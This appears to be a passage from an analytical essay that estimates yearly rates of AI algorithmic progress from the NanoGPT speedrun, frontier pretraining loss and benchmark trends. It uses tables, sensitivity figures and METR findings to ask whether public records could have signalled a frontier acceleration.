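| Quantity | Yearly factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
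| Record time, 31-fold in 22 months | 6.5 | Measured |
| Ideas invented in the contest, 1.6-fold in 22 months | 1.3 | Estimated from one researcher's classification |
| FLOP for a small GPT-2 on the same text, since 2019 | 1.6 | Estimated from logs, assuming the 2024 baseline was about as efficient as OpenAI's original |
| The same, with better text | 2.2 | Estimated from a few reproductions of GPT-2 |
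| Frontier pretraining, judged by loss | About 3 | Estimated by regression |
| Frontier models, judged by benchmark scores | About 6 | Estimated from scores and partly guessed compute |

The calculation starts from 1.6 a year because the 6.5 figure includes years of catching up and the 1.3 figure leaves out every imported idea. The loss-based frontier rate is 1.9 times as high, and the benchmark-based rate is 3.75 times as high.

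Three adjustments apply to pretraining. A total gain of G over seven years multiplies the annual improvement factor by G^(1/7), so even leaving out a tenfold gain would understate that factor by only 1.39 times.

| Adjustment | Low | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest gains that disappear in large models | 0.79 | 1.00 | Assumed |
| Better training text | 1.10 | 1.39 | Estimated |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 1.10 | 1.32 | Estimated at smaller scale |
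| **Pretraining rate, starting from 1.6** | **1.5** | **2.9** | |
| Gains that do not appear in the loss | 1.5 | 1.5 | Guessed |
| **Rate including post-training** | **2.3** | **4.4** | |

The low figure in the first row assumes that half of the contest's gain, on a logarithmic scale, carries over to frontier training. Nobody has measured that share. About 93 percent of the gain carried over to the contest's medium track, but the model there is less than three times as large.

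The low figure for text is a twofold gain over the seven years, and the high figure is the tenfold gain in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The tenfold gain already includes some benefit from a better ratio of text to parameters, so a separate factor for the Chinchilla result would count that benefit twice. The mixture-of-experts row uses total gains of twofold and sevenfold. The sevenfold gain comes from a formula for 10^22 FLOP, and the true gain at 10^26 FLOP could be higher.

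The resulting pretraining range of 1.5 to 2.9 overlaps with the loss-based frontier estimate's confidence interval of 1.8 to 5.3. If the contest's gains transfer fully, better text and mixture-of-experts models could explain the whole gap between the range and the estimate. Measurement bias could instead explain part of it. If Whitfill is right that the regression overstated the total gain over 11 years about tenfold, the yearly rate falls from 2.7 to 2.2, near the middle of the range.

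The extrapolation is harder to reconcile with the benchmark-based rate of 6. Even the upper result of 4.4 falls short of it by a factor of 1.4, and that result relies on one commentator's guess of a factor of 1.5 for post-training and other gains outside the loss. Raising the guess to 2 would close the gap, but the only reason to choose 2 is that it gives the expected answer. The benchmarks may also exaggerate general progress. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which it found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train on them easily. On the other hand, the rate of 6 could be too low if outsiders overestimate the compute of recent models.

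### Which inputs matter most

The choice of dates has by far the largest effect. Starting from 6.5 instead of 1.6 would multiply every later result by four. Including post-training changes the answer by a factor of 1.5. Uncertainties about transfer and text each change it by a factor of about 1.3, and mixture-of-experts models change it by a factor of 1.2.

A long period makes the result much less sensitive to a single surprising record. Measured in time, the seven-year rate would rise from 1.6 to 1.8 if the period ended at October's 39.9-second run, and to 2.4 if it ended at Brunborg's 6.7-second run. Over the much shorter period since January 2025, Brunborg's run more than triples the yearly rate.

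Gundlach also expects start-up work and data loading to take up a growing share of the official time as runs get shorter, and recommends measuring FLOP and tokens in future, which matters more now that a run can finish in seconds.

Small differences in a yearly rate also compound. After three years, a rate of 1.5 gives a 3.4-fold gain and a rate of 2.9 gives a 24-fold gain. The range is useful for checking whether an estimate of past progress is plausible, but it is too wide for planning a training run several years ahead.

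### One technique with a 10 percent gain

A developer deciding whether to adopt a particular method needs a different calculation. Suppose a contestant reports a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.10. The table shows how much of that gain might remain, again on a logarithmic scale.

| Reason for discount | Share kept, pessimistic | Share kept, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 70% | 100% |
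| Larger models | 28% | 100% |
| Overlap with other methods | 23% | 78% |
| **Gain left from the original 10%** | **0.4%** | **8%** |

The noise discount depends on how the contestant found the method. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation equivalent to about 1.3 percent of compute. If the contestant tried 100 useless variations once each, the best would typically look about 3 percent better than the baseline. A 10 percent gain picked this way might really be 7 percent, but a gain confirmed with many fresh runs needs almost no discount.

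The discount for size is based on results for Muon, whose advantage over AdamW fell with size from 1.4 to 1.1 in one study and stayed at 1.4 in another. The overlap figures come from Gundlach and colleagues' experiment with four transformer components. The product of the components' separate gains was 3.55, but their combined gain was 1.33 or 2.7, depending on how it was measured. A developer that already uses the trick, or something equivalent, gains nothing from it.

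These shares are borrowed assumptions, and all three pessimistic cases are unlikely to occur together, but they still matter to the decision. On a $100 million run, the final gain would save between about $400,000 and $7 million. The smaller saving would not justify even a 1 percent chance of ruining the run.

The estimate may need to be lowered further if an AI agent found the improvement. In METR's experiment, only 50 to 60 percent of the best agents' confirmed speed-up came from ideas that the speedrun's maintainer would have merged. Applying that share here would reduce the optimistic result from 8 to about 4 percent.

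Repeating the runs is the check that takes the least compute, followed by a test at a larger size. The discount for overlap is the hardest for an outsider to estimate, because it depends on methods that frontier developers keep secret. A developer can measure the overlap by adding the trick to its own code.

The overlap discount doesn't apply to the yearly rate calculated earlier. That calculation uses the contest as a sample of how quickly methods improve, so it doesn't matter whether a frontier developer found the same methods first.

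### Would the contest have signalled the frontier acceleration?

Someone watching only the speedrun would probably not have noticed the acceleration at frontier developers until long after it began. The table compares the speedrun's pace with frontier measures over the same periods. The rates for short periods are rough because some record dates are known only to the month.

| Period | Contest, yearly factor | Frontier |
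|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 70 | Benchmark scores speed up; OpenAI's pretraining loss is nearly flat |
| January to May 2025 | 1.05 | Scores keep rising at the faster pace |
| July to October 2025 | 2.4 | Anthropic's faster progress begins around October |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | About 3 | OpenAI's loss starts to fall steeply in about February |
| March to June 2026 | About 1.5 | OpenAI's loss continues to fall steeply |
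| June to late October 2026, ending at 39.9 s | About 6 | METR finds Anthropic's progress about twice as fast as before |

The speedrun and frontier models both improved quickly in 2024, but for unrelated reasons. Contestants were adopting published pretraining methods, while the gain in benchmark scores came with reasoning models. In Epoch AI's analysis, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models best predicted later results on the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. *metr time horizons now 10x year* reports a similar acceleration in the length of tasks that models can complete, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year by early 2026. The speedrun has no reasoning stage, so it couldn't have shown this change.

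Pretraining should be a fairer test, but the contest made its fastest early progress while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and slowed during the steep improvement that thezvi dates from GPT-5.3. A backlog of unused research at OpenAI could explain the mismatch, since contestants can submit an improvement the day they find it.

The revival of the contest in the second half of 2025 looks more like an early signal, since it came shortly before the acceleration at Anthropic. But so few people compete that a handful of them could have caused the revival. METR attributes 90 percent of the total speed-up to the top 10 of 38 contributors. One of the two contestants it interviewed set eight records and was active from about September or October to December, trying something most days. An observer at the time could not have distinguished that person's enthusiasm from a general improvement in AI research.

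The expected signal was also small compared with the contest's usual variation. Doubling the pace of progress would fit two years' gains into one, raising a yearly factor from 2 to 4. The contest's yearly factor had already moved between 1.05 and about 3 within roughly a year. The optimizer track is no clearer. The best human result in Prime Intellect's May experiment was 2,990 steps, and by August a contestant had claimed 2,600. At that pace, a year's gain would be about 1.75-fold.

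The yearly range calculated above, 2.3 to 4.4, fails the same test. Cotra's conversion of METR's finding implies that Anthropic's algorithms improved 27-fold in a year, assuming that algorithms and compute had each been contributing a factor of 3. Even if the acceleration was only 1.3-fold, the low end of what METR considers plausible, the same conversion gives about 5.8. Both figures are above the range. A seven-year average can't show a change in the last year or how far one developer has moved ahead of the field.

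Using the contest's latest rate instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. The factor of 3 from October to March would have raised the top of the range to about 8. Three months later, the new rate of 1.5 would have lowered it to about 4, although OpenAI's loss was then falling faster than at any time since GPT-4.

Revenue growth is weak independent evidence of the frontier acceleration. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

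### Other public records of discovery

The speedrun was not unusual among public optimisation problems. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared many public records and looked for changes in slope, taking January 2026 as a likely date for AI's effects to appear. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that mistakes probably remain.

Reports of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. The file-transfer program cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, while the encryption library OpenSSL went from 6 to 39 by early August. Mathematics had probably accelerated too. Monthly combinatorics papers, for example, roughly doubled between January and July, though it was hard to judge how important the extra work was.

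None of the seven optimisation records showed a comparable change. The chess program Stockfish continued to gain about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware. The commercial solver Gurobi gained 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent in its four annual releases to 2025, but yearly data could not yet show any effect in 2026. METR counted five contributions attributed to AI in the NanoGPT speedrun, and they accounted for a fairly small share of total progress. One recent AI result was larger than the earlier ones. Wang credits the company Recursive's AI research with cutting the record by 3 percent in June, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

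METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system could improve on the best known results for five optimisation problems at trivial cost. It suggests that people may have spent more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, that models may be better suited to some fields, or that some of the records may be poor measures of discovery. Developers may also be keeping their optimisations secret. METR adds that some human entries in the speedrun could have involved uncredited AI, in which case counting AI-attributed records would understate AI's effect.

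The slow speedrun reassured some observers prematurely. METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who joked that the small return on so many tokens meant at least a few more nights of good sleep. METR's review of Anthropic, published less than three months after the August note, found that the company had been speeding up since about October 2025, while the public optimisation records still looked ordinary.

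Two of METR's seven series then changed abruptly in October, when the speedrun record fell tenfold and OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying large matrices. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent that describes how the work grows with matrix size by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. The AI-generated result lowered it to 2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A public record can therefore stay on its old trend for months after AI has begun to speed up research inside a company, then jump by more than the trend would have produced in years.

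Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 may lengthen that delay. METR notes that the limits extend to work on pretraining systems. If they also affect speedrun entries, contestants who use the public model have weaker AI help than Anthropic's own staff, and the contest results will understate how much AI contributes inside the company.
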